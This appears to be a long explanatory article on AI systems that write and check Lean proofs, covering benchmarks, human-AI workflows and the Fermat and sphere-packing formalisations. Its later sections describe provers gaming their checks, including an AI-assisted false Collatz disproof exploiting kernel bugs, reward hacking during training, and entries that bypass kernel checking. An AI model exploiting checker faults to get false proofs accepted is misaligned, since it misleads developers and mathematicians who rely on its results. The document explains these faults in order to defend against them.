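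When a lemma fails, the system needs to find out whether it is false or merely hard. Goedel-Architect, a 2026 system that Stoskopf describes, makes this diagnosis for every failure. If the lemma is wrong, the system changes the plan. If it is too hard, the system keeps trying or splits it further. Here, trying a = b = 2 is enough to show that the lemma is wrong. The model goes back to x + 1 = a, sees that x should be a − 1, and replaces everything after `by`:

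```lean
  have hx : 0 < a - 1 := by omega
  have hy : 0 < b - 1 := by omega
  have h : a * b =
      (a - 1) * (b - 1) + (a - 1) * 1 + (b - 1) * 1 + 1 := by ring
  exact ⟨a - 1, b - 1, 1, hx, hy, by norm_num, h⟩
```

Now all three lemmas go through and no `sorry` remains, so the theorem is proved.

Hilbert, a framework from 2025, splits a hard goal into lemmas and splits those again when necessary. A general model can plan the argument while a specialised one writes the Lean code. The plan is the weak point, because if one of twenty lemmas is false, the system may have to discard most of the other nineteen even after proving them.

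### General-purpose models with Lean as a tool

By 2026, many systems let a general-purpose model choose the method. The model worked as an agent, meaning that it used tools in a loop and chose each action itself. It could write a sketch, test a tactic, search the library or start again.

According to Stoskopf, Baudart and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 access to Rocq, and it proved ten of the twelve problems from the 2025 Putnam competition. The run involved 12,427 tool calls and 141 subagents, which are further copies of the model working on parts of the task. Kung, Song and colleagues, who built a framework for general-purpose models, wrote in *LEAP* (June 2026) that such models reason well informally but struggle to produce proofs that Lean accepts.

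By October, several general-purpose models no longer struggled with graduate-level exercises when they had even a simple harness. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) gives each model a problem in ordinary language together with its formal statement. The model has up to 40 turns to search Mathlib and run Lean code, and it can submit one proof. The 100 test problems come from qualifying exams and textbooks and are not public. As of 29 October, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 had solved all of them, as had AlephProver, a specialised system from Logical Intelligence. Four other general-purpose models had each solved 99.

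A model can score low on this test for reasons other than weak mathematics. DeepSeek V4 scored only 16% because it usually used up its turns without submitting anything, but nearly every proof it did submit was correct.

The table shows how designs and budgets have changed. The systems took different tests, so it is not a ranking.

| System | Design | Compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof (2024) | Search in Lean with a specially trained model | Up to three days per problem | 3 of 6 olympiad problems |
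| Goedel-Prover (2025) | Whole proofs | 32 attempts per problem | 57.6% of miniF2F |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 (2025) | Parallel attempts and long runs of repair | Longest successful run about 53 hours | 580 of 660 PutnamBench problems |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Rocq (2026) | General model with subagents | About 1.9 billion tokens in total | 10 of 12 Putnam problems |
| AlephProver (2026) | Specialised system | $9.35 per problem on average | 100 of 100 on ProofBench |
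| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (2026) | General model with library search and Lean | $0.56 per problem on average | 100 of 100 on ProofBench |

### Finding theorems in the library

In the first section, `h₁.add h₂` replaced five tactics because Mathlib already contains the theorem about even numbers. To use it, a model has to know that the theorem exists and its exact name. Mathlib has more than 1.5 million lines, too many to show a model at once. It also keeps changing, so a name the model learned in training may be out of date.

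Retrieval means searching the library for theorems likely to help with the current goal and showing them to the model. LeanDojo made this part of a Lean prover in 2023. Hou's prover for Isabelle retrieves theorems in two stages. A fast method compares the text of the goal with that of every theorem and selects a pool of candidates. One version of this method turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and measures the angle between the vectors. A slower model can then process the goal together with each candidate and reorder the pool.

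Hou trains the retrieval models on successful proofs. Theorems the proof used count as good suggestions, and theorems the search retrieved but the proof did not use count as bad ones. These labels are imperfect because an unused theorem might have led to another proof.

An agent can also search for theorems itself. Vals AI found that the strongest models tended to look for a specific lemma, test it in Lean and submit. Weaker models often searched repeatedly for a theorem that doesn't exist, trying variations of its name instead of changing their approach. This wastes turns, but Lean reports an error when a proof refers to a theorem that isn't in the library, so an invented theorem can't end up in an accepted proof. In First Proof, by contrast, a referee had to notice the theorem that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had invented.

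### Training against the checker

There are millions of informal mathematical texts, but all the formal libraries together have only a few million lines. General training partly makes up for this shortage. According to Stoskopf, GPT-f gained 11 percentage points from training on general text before formal proofs. Developers can also create new training data by using a checker to pick out the correct proofs from a model's own output.

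Expert iteration trains a prover in rounds. Developers collect many formal statements, often by having a model translate informal problems. The current prover attempts each statement many times, and Lean checks the results. The developers train the prover on the accepted proofs and start the next round, where it can solve some statements that were too hard before. Goedel-Prover's developers generated 1.64 million statements by translation and obtained accepted proofs for more than 800,000.

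Reinforcement learning, which Google DeepMind used for AlphaProof, also uses failed attempts. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if not. Training makes the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely. In one common version, the update depends on how far an attempt's reward is from the average for the same theorem. If 4 out of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. If all 16 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the theorem. Developers therefore need statements that the model can prove some of the time.

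The checker's acceptance is an unusually reliable reward for training. A model rewarded by another model that grades too leniently could learn to write persuasive but incorrect proofs. Style doesn't affect whether Lean's kernel accepts a proof, although provers have sometimes exploited faults in the software around the kernel.

But the reward depends only on the proof of the formal statement. A bad translation might produce a theorem about a natural number n with the hypothesis n < 0. No such number exists, so any conclusion follows, and a one-line proof earns the same reward as a page of real mathematics. With enough statements of this kind in the training data, a prover will learn to look for contradictions in the hypotheses. Stoskopf calls the quality of the statements the weak point of this kind of training. When a prover fails, the developers also don't know whether the statement was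 too hard or false.

The reward also doesn't depend on whether a theorem is interesting or its proof readable. In one of Stoskopf's examples, a prover's search found a proof 1,097 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). ProofOptimizer, a system that shortens formal proofs, reduced it to 76 tokens.

### Success within k attempts

Researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If a prover has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

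1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeds is about 81%. Counting a problem as solved when any attempt succeeds is a fair way to measure a formal prover, because Lean identifies the successful attempts and nobody has to read the failed ones. For informal proofs, the same number would be misleading unless someone could reliably pick out a correct proof.

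The formula applies to a single problem, and extra attempts don't help with problems that the prover can't solve at all. Rongge (2026) announced LeanCat, a set of 100 category theory tasks, on a Lean forum. The best result was 8.25% with one attempt and 12% with four. If every task had the same 8.25% chance of being solved per attempt, four attempts would have solved about 29%, so the successes must have been concentrated on a few tasks.

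A score for k attempts also shouldn't be compared directly with one for k rounds of revision, since each revision builds on the last. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (Klingner, Bladek and colleagues, 2026) reports the two separately, as pass@k and refine@k. For agents, money or time is often a better measure of effort. Vals AI first ran AlephProver with a limit of $75 per problem, and it solved all but one of the 100 problems. It failed to solve the remaining problem in three more runs at that limit, but solved it for $113 when the limit was $500.

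### Old benchmarks and new ones

Early Lean provers solved about a quarter of miniF2F, and by 2025 the best solved 99%. Progress was even faster on PutnamBench, a collection of undergraduate competition problems. Goedel-Prover led the ranking in early 2025 with seven solved problems, and by the end of that year Seed-Prover 1.5 had solved 580. Stoskopf considers both benchmarks nearly saturated, meaning they can no longer distinguish the best systems. ProofBench has now reached the same point, with eight systems scoring 99 or 100%. *Live Lean Triathlon*, by Cao, Qiu and colleagues, responds with a continually updated benchmark that varies how much mathematical guidance the prover gets.

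All three saturated tests use isolated theorems. In a real formalisation project, a theorem often depends on definitions and lemmas that exist only in that project. RLMEval takes 613 theorems from six such projects, and the best result in 2025 was 10.3% with 128 attempts. In SorryDB, a prover must replace a `sorry` in someone's working code, and the best single system completed 30.3% of 1,000 tasks. Both results predate the models that solved all of ProofBench, so current systems would probably do better.

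The hardest current test is lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*. It consists mainly of difficult theorems that already have a published informal proof and need at most about a page of definitions beyond Mathlib. Anyone can submit a solution, and lean-eval's *Lean Eval* explains that both Lean's own checker and an independent checker, NanoDa, must accept it. On 1 June 2026, ByteDance's Seed Prover led with 45 solved problems. By late November, Axiom Prover had solved 264 and a team called Humanfia 262. The organisers had added problems, so the rise from 45 to 264 doesn't measure progress exactly. But the solved problems now include the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, a famous problem in geometry that Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had only recently proved.

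The leaderboard shows what a determined team can achieve, but it doesn't measure how often a model succeeds, because it counts solved problems without recording how many attempts failed or what they cost. According to leanprover's *lean-eval-leaderboard* (2026), a solved problem stays on a participant's record permanently, and participants supply the model names themselves. The team Humanfia is listed under a label that includes "GPT 5.6 sol" but says it used other models, mainly Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, for its hardest proofs.

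Humanfia's largest submissions use the sketch method. Agents split the statement into parts that they may not change afterwards, prove the parts in parallel and check every step. For a 2013 theorem by John Pardon about symmetries of three-dimensional spaces, this produced 5,271 Lean files. A full check on four processors took 2 hours and 47 minutes. The models wrote the entire proof, according to lean-eval, but they followed Pardon's published argument. People built the system that coordinated the agents, prepared its starting material and chose which existing Lean code it could use.

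## How can people and models share the work of building a proof?

In Humanfia's proof of Pardon's theorem, people did the preparation and models wrote the whole proof. Other projects divide the work differently. A person can write the formal proof with suggestions from a model, write a plan and leave the lemmas to models, steer an informal search, or get involved only once there is a formal statement to compare with the informal one. The choice affects how much human time a proof takes and which mistakes people can notice.

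### Taking suggestions from a model

Someone who writes a Lean proof by hand spends much of the time looking up lemma names and trying tactics. *Lean Copilot* (Song, Yang and Anandkumar, 2024) provides three tools that do some of this work inside Lean's editor. `suggest_tactics` sends the current goal to a language model, which proposes several next steps. The tool tries each one in Lean, drops those that cause an error, and shows the rest with the goals they would leave. The user clicks a step to insert it. `search_proof` looks for a complete proof, and `select_premises` lists library theorems that may help.

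In the even-numbers theorem, suppose the user has unpacked both hypotheses and asks for the next step. A model might suggest `use s + t` and also the mistaken `use s + s`. The tool would show both, because neither causes an error at that point. The user has to look at the remaining goals and see that a + b = s + s + (s + s) doesn't follow from the hypotheses.

The researchers tested the tools on *Mathematics in Lean*, a textbook, and compared them with aesop, a search tool that tries tactics from a fixed list. A person had to enter an average of 2.08 steps by hand with `search_proof`, compared with 3.86 with aesop. Without any human help, `search_proof` automated 74.2% of the steps and aesop 40.1%. `search_proof` uses aesop's own search and adds the model's suggestions to the list for each goal, so the improvement very probably comes from the model.

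This is weak evidence about today's models. The default model, ReProver, dates from 2023 and runs on a laptop without a graphics processor. With the general-purpose models that solved all of ProofBench, a person would probably need to enter few steps in a textbook exercise. The experiment also counted steps rather than minutes, so a step that takes an hour to find counted the same as an obvious one.

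As models get stronger, the person writes less of the proof and does more of the planning. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert in formal verification describes working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code completed many complex proof steps on its own, but the expert still had to act as its "project manager" and guide it through the whole formalisation.

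### Writing a blueprint for models to fill in

A blueprint records much of this guidance before the models start. Writing one can take a lot of work, as the project on sphere packing in eight dimensions shows.

The problem is to find the densest way to pack equal balls in eight-dimensional space. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that the best packing places the balls on a regular grid of points known as the E₈ lattice. They then fill π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%. Her proof relies on a theorem by Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies. Take a smooth, rapidly decreasing function f that is not zero everywhere. Suppose that f is never positive at distance 1 or more from the origin, and that its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a combination of waves, is never negative. Then no packing can have a density above

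f(0) / f̂(0) × (volume of a ball of radius ½).

Viazovska constructed a "magic" function for which this bound is exactly π⁴/384.

She and Sidharth Hariharan began to formalise the proof in March 2024. The project's website, *Formalising Sphere Packing in Lean*, offers volunteers the blueprint and a graph that shows which results depend on which. As Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, recount, people had written about 20,000 lines of Lean before Gauss, a system from the company Math, Inc., finished the proof. Those lines included the main theorem:

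```lean
theorem SpherePacking.MainTheorem :
    SpherePackingConstant 8 = E8Packing.density
```

The statement is short because people had already defined a sphere packing, its density, the highest possible density in each dimension, and the E₈ packing.

They had also made decisions that a reader of the original paper never faces. Viazovska's function is a sum of integrals along paths in the complex plane. In a written proof the exact path doesn't matter, but a Lean definition has to specify one. The team chose paths made of horizontal and vertical segments, because Mathlib already had the theorem needed to deform rectangular paths.

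An important part of the proof was still missing. The magic function combines two functions, a and b, and the proof requires showing that the Fourier transform leaves a unchanged and reverses the sign of b. This involves deforming paths of another shape, which touch the real line, where some of the functions are undefined. In five days, Gauss proved this and everything else the main theorem still needed. The human contributors had expected the remaining work to take months, according to Live Science's *AI just verified a proof*.

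Gauss brought the project to about 80,000 lines, and a clean-up pass cut this to 60,000. Hariharan and colleagues report that generating the proof was easier than cleaning it up. Some of Gauss's proofs ran to hundreds of lines, while others established trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2 or special cases of theorems already in Mathlib. Gauss also repeated arguments where a person would have written one reusable lemma. The team is still investigating how closely the code follows the blueprint.

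These faults matter because nobody doubted Viazovska's theorem. The participants wanted to understand the proof better and build a library for later work, and a finished proof that is hard to read serves neither purpose well. It also disrupted participants' own plans. Hariharan told Scientific American that his team had planned to base a student's undergraduate thesis on part of the formalisation. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. said that in their excitement they had not fully considered the consequences.

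A blueprint can be much less detailed than this one. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where anyone with an AI agent can contribute to a formalisation. The person who starts a project, called the captain, is responsible for the main theorem, the definitions it needs and a list of milestone lemmas. The captain's agent drafts these in Lean, but the captain must confirm each statement individually, and a moderator reviews the project before it opens. For captains who don't read Lean, a separate model translates each formal statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the source, and the captain compares the two.

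After that, agents can add any number of lemmas without human review. An agent may prove a theorem from lemmas that are still open, and the platform marks the theorem as proved once all those lemmas are proved. A false lemma can waste effort, but since nobody can prove it, it can't complete the proof of anything else. In one project, an agent built part of its argument on a lemma that a second agent then disproved. The first agent added a missing boundary condition, and the corrected lemma completed that part of the proof.

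### Steering an informal search

A blueprint requires a known argument. When there is no proof yet, or not even a precise conjecture, a person can instead steer a model through an informal search. *A Human-AI Collaborative Workflow for Mathematical Discovery* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-part procedure for this.

First, the researchers give the model a rough idea, and it proposes objects to study, assumptions and questions. The researchers test these on the smallest examples they can find and turn the ones that hold up into precise statements. Once they have a target, they give the model their own ideas for a proof, and it returns proof sketches, simpler problems that would be enough to prove the target, or possible counterexamples. Where the conclusion is still open, the model suggests theorems or constructions with some numerical evidence, and the researchers decide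 which are worth proving. They write the final statements and proofs themselves.

Their main example began with the idea of combining quantum algorithms with optimisation on curved spaces. The model listed possible directions, which the researchers used as a rough guide for their reading and discussions. After several rounds they settled on Grover's algorithm, a quantum method that finds one item among N in about √N steps, and on gradient methods, which repeatedly move in the direction of steepest improvement. The resulting theory includes a bound of order √N log(1/ε) on the work needed to get within an error of ε. A companion paper contains the mathematics.

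The researchers keep control of the assumptions throughout. For example, someone might ask a model to prove that every continuous function on the real line that is never negative has a smallest value. This is false, because eˣ is always positive but gets as close to zero as we like. The model might nevertheless apply a standard theorem that holds only on a closed, bounded interval. A person who tries eˣ will find the hidden assumption, and must then decide whether a theorem about intervals would still serve their purpose.

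Li and colleagues consider such testing one of the hardest parts of research to delegate. A model can propose tests and write the code for them, but an expert has to run them, judge the results and look for hidden assumptions. The final proofs also depend on expert checking, so they can contain the kinds of error that First Proof's referees found in models' informal proofs. Numerical experiments help reject false conjectures but can't prove that a conjecture is true.

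The paper documents three case studies and states that it does not test whether the workflow generalises. The case studies show how experts can use a model in research, but not how often the workflow succeeds or whether it saves time.

### Comparing only the premises and the conclusion

The person does the least in Le Duc and Liberti's protocol, which uses two copies of GPT-5. The person only checks that the Lean version has the same premises and conclusion as the original, and then Lean checks the formal proof. If either check fails, the protocol rejects the proof.

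The paper briefly argues that this is enough. If the person and Lean both make no errors, the formal proof has the right premises and conclusion, and each step between them is valid, so it proves the theorem. The informal proof might still be wrong, which the paper accepts to keep the person's work small.

The argument for the protocol was sound, but in practice the models could not yet do their share, and the human work did not stay small. People had to do part of the slow formalisation. The authors also asked outside experts to verify the proofs, so the results were still provisional in November 2025.

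Nine months later, models could do this for Fermat's Last Theorem, one of the most famous theorems in mathematics. It says that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The first correct proof, which Andrew Wiles published in 1995, was 129 pages long. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a team of Claude agents started on 7 August 2026 and finished on 17 August. The agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's statements and proved them. People wrote the one-line goal and no other Lean or mathematics. They occasionally offered encouragement or commented on priorities, for example that a certain construction "sounds high priority".

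People had contributed a great deal before the run began, though. The agents followed a published account of the proof by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor. They built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from two human-led projects, one of which also supplied the blueprint for the opening part of the argument. According to Anthropic's announcement, several earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The run succeeded after the team switched to Prove2Me, which records every statement and what it depends on. Unlike Alpöge's work with Claude on the Riemann Hypothesis, the run didn't require finding a new proof.

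The agents did some of the work of a human blueprint author by reviewing one another. They usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and caught several false ones early. But on the last day, one reviewing agent approved a false lemma because it had argued about a case without computing it. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample before anyone started a proof.

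Fermat's Last Theorem is close to an ideal case for leaving everything but the statement to models. A schoolchild can understand the statement, and Mathlib already contained a version to compare it with. A person checking the sphere-packing theorem in the same way would also have to read the definitions of density and of the E₈ packing. For a theorem about newly invented objects, the definitions might take longer to check than the statement.

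### What large projects cost

The table compares the accounts of five recent projects. The day counts cover the part that models did, except for the textbook, where they cover the whole project.

| Project | What people supplied | Days | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere packing, dimension 8 | Blueprint, definitions and about 20,000 lines, over two years | 5 | 60,000 after clean-up |
| Sphere packing, dimension 24 | The published paper | About 14 | 120,000 or 200,000 |
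| *Bandit Algorithms*, a textbook | Checked goals, definitions and milestones, from two contributors | 13 | 151,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | One-line goal and comments on priorities, plus earlier human-written files | 11 | 13 million |
| Stacks Project | The text of 7,654 pages, other work not reported | Not reported | 16 million |

Poiroux told Scientific American that his company gave Gauss only the paper on the 24-dimensional sphere-packing theorem and that the result had around 120,000 lines. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI*, from Viazovska's university, gives a figure of over 200,000. The larger figure might include the eight-dimensional proof, although EPFL gives it for dimension 24 alone. Math, Inc. (2026) says that Gauss cut its code from a peak of 500,000 lines to about 200,000 for release, so line counts depend as much on how tidy the code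 is as on the mathematics.

The textbook is one of four projects for which Chen and colleagues report costs. Its two contributors ran six agents on ordinary subscriptions, at an estimated cost of $400. An earlier project by another group used 30,000 agents to formalise a combinatorics textbook of similar length in Lean, for about $100,000. These costs aren't directly comparable, because the books differ and the newer project paid a flat fee rather than a metered price and used stronger models. Chen and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the models from that of their platform.

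The evidence is weakest for the Stacks Project, an open reference work on algebraic geometry that Johan de Jong of Columbia University started in 2005. The company AxiomMath announced that its agents had translated it into about 16 million lines of Lean, roughly 2,100 per page, according to UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project*, which relies on a report by TechCrunch. The article doesn't say how long this took, what people contributed, or whether anyone outside the company has compared the formal definitions with the text. That comparison would be a large job, because readers may want to rely on thousands of statements in a reference work, whereas the Fermat project has one.

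It is also misleading to compare the 11 days for Fermat with the timescale of Kevin Buzzard's project at Imperial College London. His team had a million pounds and five years to formalise the theorem, according to Spektrum's *Lean-Beweisprüfer*. Its goal for those years is to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s, and to write general, readable code that can go into Mathlib. Claude's proof is complete, but it proves several of the major theorems it relies on only in the special cases it needs.

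It would also be hard to maintain. According to an assessment that Claude wrote at Anthropic's request and Anthropic published, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word. When the team moved the code to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib, 19% of the proof files needed individual repair. Building the whole proof takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take about five months. Buzzard was more positive about its use and said the project shows that machine-written formalisations are now robust enough to build on.

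### Choosing a design

Nobody seems to have measured how many human hours each of the four designs takes, so the second column below describes only when people have to work. The other two columns are judgements based on how each design works.

| Design | Human hours | What the person must understand | Errors the person can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person writes the proof, model suggests steps | Throughout the proof | The argument and Lean | Bad definitions, hopeless subgoals, needless detours |
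| Person writes a blueprint, models prove the lemmas | Mostly before the models start, up to years for a large project | The whole argument and the formal definitions | Wrong definitions, false lemmas, missing steps in the plan |
| Person steers an informal search | In every round, and again for the final proof | The field, well enough to test each claim | Hidden assumptions, gaps, uninteresting results |
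| Person compares premises and conclusion | Mostly at the end, and more if the formalisation stalls | The statement and every definition in it | Missing or extra premises, a changed conclusion |

People learn less when they do less of the work. Someone who has only compared two statements knows that the theorem is true, but lacks the understanding of why it is true that comes from writing a blueprint. For a well-known theorem with a short statement, the comparison may be enough. A blueprint seems better when people want to reuse the definitions or teach the argument, even if a model could do without one. Steering makes sense when the right theorem is still unknown, and a proof assistant can then check the result.

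These arguments rest mostly on how the systems are designed, because there are few user studies. Song and colleagues mention two by Collins and co-authors: a 2023 study of language models that help mathematicians through conversation, and a 2024 study of how people and models interact when they prove theorems in Isabelle. Both predate the models that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem. The Galois post describes one expert's experience, and the accounts of the large projects come mainly from people who took part in them or built the systems. A useful experiment would assign mathematicians to different designs, plant an error in one of the definitions, and record how long they work and how many find the error.

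## Can a false proof be accepted?

Someone who checks only the premises and the conclusion relies on the proof assistant to check everything in between, and a proof assistant can accept an invalid proof. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if even numbers are repeatedly halved and odd numbers are multiplied by three and increased by one. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, the main independent checker, accepted it. But the disproof was invalid because it exploited a bug in the kernel.

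A bug that lets a kernel accept false statements is usually called a soundness bug, as *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains. One such bug is enough to make every statement provable. Lean has a statement called `False`, which should have no proof, and every other statement follows from it. Anyone who can prove `False` can therefore prove the Riemann Hypothesis, or its negation, in one more line.

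### Two bugs in two checkers

The bug concerned inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to build their objects. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of a natural number. In a nested inductive type, an object can contain others of the same type inside another structure, as when a tree consists of a node and a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates nested types into simpler ones. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that this translation dropped part of certain unusual definitions, so the kernel never checked whether that part made sense.

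Nobody would have triggered this by accident, because Lean's front end, which turns what a user types into terms for the kernel, would have rejected the invalid definition. But a Lean file can also contain programs, and a program can send a definition directly to the kernel. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of `False` and reported it, and the developers had a fix one hour later.

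nanoda is a separate program that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, another programming language. It did check the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug of its own. The false disproof passed both because the kernel never looked at the one expression that nanoda wrongly accepted. Bailey's program no longer had this bug by the time Gopinathan reported the one in Lean, but the version that accepted Kumar's file was a week old. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

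De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed a different bug in each checker, but that users need current versions of both. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, is less convinced. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He would rather not store proofs at all. In the LCF design, the programming language ensures that only the kernel can create a theorem, so the system can discard a proof once the kernel has checked it. Stored proofs take up a lot of memory, and Paulson argues that the systems that use them also seem to put too much into their kernels. He adds that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

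Paulson may be right about the record, but the Collatz case is weak evidence against second checkers, because an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the file. The case does weaken one common argument for them, that two separately written programs are unlikely to share a bug. That is a good reason to expect a second checker to catch an honest mistake, but someone who builds a proof to deceive both checkers can exploit a different bug in each.

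Soundness bugs used to be rare. According to Carneiro, nobody reported one in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its release history. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that using several checkers worked well for many years. In 2026, however, AI models became very good at finding bugs, and developers saw a short spike of such bugs in Lean's kernel, its independent checkers and other proof assistants.

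### The rest of the trusted base

A false theorem can also get in without a kernel bug. The simplest way is to add a false axiom, which `#print axioms` reveals.

Compiled computation is a less obvious risk. For instance, Lean can prove that a large number is prime by running an algorithm that tests it. With the tactic `decide`, the kernel runs the algorithm, which is slow but adds nothing to the trusted base. With `native_decide`, Lean compiles the algorithm into machine code, runs it and treats the answer as an axiom. This is much faster, but a bug in the compiler, which is far larger than the kernel, could produce a false theorem. The command `#print axioms` lists the extra axiom.

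After Lean checks a file, it saves a compiled version. When another file imports it, Lean loads the compiled version without checking the proofs again. This saves time, but anyone who downloads compiled files has to trust whoever made them.

Checking a Lean file also means running code from it, because a file can define its own tactics. Kevin Buzzard put Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files. Such code can also interfere with the check. Lean keeps a list of the definitions and theorems it has accepted, and a program can add an entry with kernel checking turned off.

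*AXLE* (2026), which describes a cloud service for checking Lean proofs, reports that the service's light check accepts a proof of `False` added in this way, because the check assumes that every entry went through the kernel. The paper says that the service's intended users aren't trying to cheat and don't produce such files, and it recommends a stricter checker for hostile or unfamiliar code. It isn't clear whether a language model whose only goal is to get a proof accepted should be treated as one of the intended users or as a source of such code.

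### Training a prover on a faulty check

Reinforcement learning can reward a prover for exploiting a fault in the check that it found by chance. Suppose that a model makes sixteen attempts at a theorem it cannot prove, and one contains a trick that the faulty check accepts. The common update rule from the section on provers subtracts the average reward, here 1/16, from the reward for each attempt. The trick therefore gets a weight of about +0.94, and each failed attempt about −0.06. On an easier theorem, where twelve of the other attempts were real proofs, the trick would get only about +0.19. Training therefore reinforces the trick most strongly on theorems that the model cannot prove.

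If a prover in training finds a trick that gets false proofs accepted, the trick may work on any theorem, so its use can spread quickly. The prover's measured success rate then rises, which developers could mistake for better mathematics. The fault may also be outside the kernel. For example, a harness might search Lean's output for error messages and count a crashed run as a success because it finds none. Developers could look for such faults by mixing some false statements into the training set and investigating any that the check accepts as proved.

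Breitner, who works on Lean at the Lean FRO, has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. The supposed examples he knows of were publicity stunts in which someone made the agent look sneaky. This is reassuring about agents that people use to write proofs, but less so about training, where a prover can come across a fault by chance and learn to exploit it because doing so is rewarded.

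### Checking the proof again

Replaying a proof can reveal a theorem that skipped the kernel, which listing the theorem's axioms doesn't. A replay tool such as lean4checker starts from a clean state and sends the compiled definitions and theorems through the kernel. This replay rejects the false proof that AXLE's light check accepts. The contributors to the Equational Theories Project, a large collaboration on which algebraic laws imply which others, replayed their results with lean4checker and also used lean4lean, Carneiro's independent checker.

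A replay can still accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. In the even-numbers example, someone could submit a file with its own definition of `Even` that holds for every integer, and prove `sum_of_evens` for that definition. The theorem would look right, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof.

Comparator, a tool from the Lean FRO, prevents this substitution. The person who wants the proof writes a separate challenge file, which contains the statement with `sorry` as its proof and imports only libraries they trust. Comparator checks that the submitted theorem has the same statement, including all the definitions behind it, that it uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts its proof. The substituted definition of `Even` would differ from Mathlib's, so the submission would fail. By August 2026 Anthropic was calling Comparator the standard validation tool. Comparator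 cannot check whether the challenge file means what its author intended.

Catching a false proof that exploits a soundness bug in Lean's kernel requires checking the proof with a different kernel. Lean can export a proof as a data file that lists every definition and proof term but contains no tactics or other programs, so malicious code in the original files cannot affect a checker that reads the export. Lean's October 2026 release made exported proofs easier to check, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). The command `lake check` exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel inside a sandbox. With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs four other checkers, including nanoda and lean4lean, and a version of the official kernel that stops when its memory becomes corrupted, where the normal version might return a wrong answer.

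Many more checkers are now available. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection that Breitner and others promote, had 36 in December 2026. Checkers can share code or ideas, so they provide somewhat less protection than the same number of independent ones would. For example, Carneiro ported lean4lean's treatment of inductive types from the official kernel, so it had the same bug that Kumar's disproof exploited.

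### What a verified checker proves

More checkers make a shared failure less likely, but they cannot rule it out. A *verified checker* comes with a proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. The first verified checker for Lean was con-leche. Claude wrote both the checker and its proof of correctness, under Breitner's close supervision.

Con-leche's correctness proof interprets Lean's logic in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Each type becomes a set, and each object of that type becomes an element of the set. A proof that A implies B becomes a function from the set for A to the set for B, so applying it to a proof of A gives an element of the set for B. `False` becomes the empty set, so a proof of `False` would have to be an element of the empty set, which is impossible. The correctness proof shows that this interpretation works for every collection of definitions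 and theorems the program accepts, so the program can never accept a proof of `False`.

Starting in late July, Breitner first had Claude build a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but he abandoned it because the extra bookkeeping made it too slow. Con-leche needs no such bookkeeping because its proof covers every possible run in advance. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

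The correctness proof itself assumes that set theory is consistent, meaning that it contains no contradiction. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so some such assumption is unavoidable. This one is mild, since an inconsistency in set theory would affect mathematics well beyond Lean. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates set theory into a type theory like Lean's and a version of that type theory back into set theory. The translation back needs extra axioms asserting that certain extremely large sets exist.

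The assumption about software is more awkward because the official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct, and bugs in that kernel were the reason for writing con-leche. The argument isn't entirely circular, since a kernel bug would matter only if this proof exploited it, and people can recheck the proof with other programs. But someone still has to read the theorem and decide whether it states the intended property.

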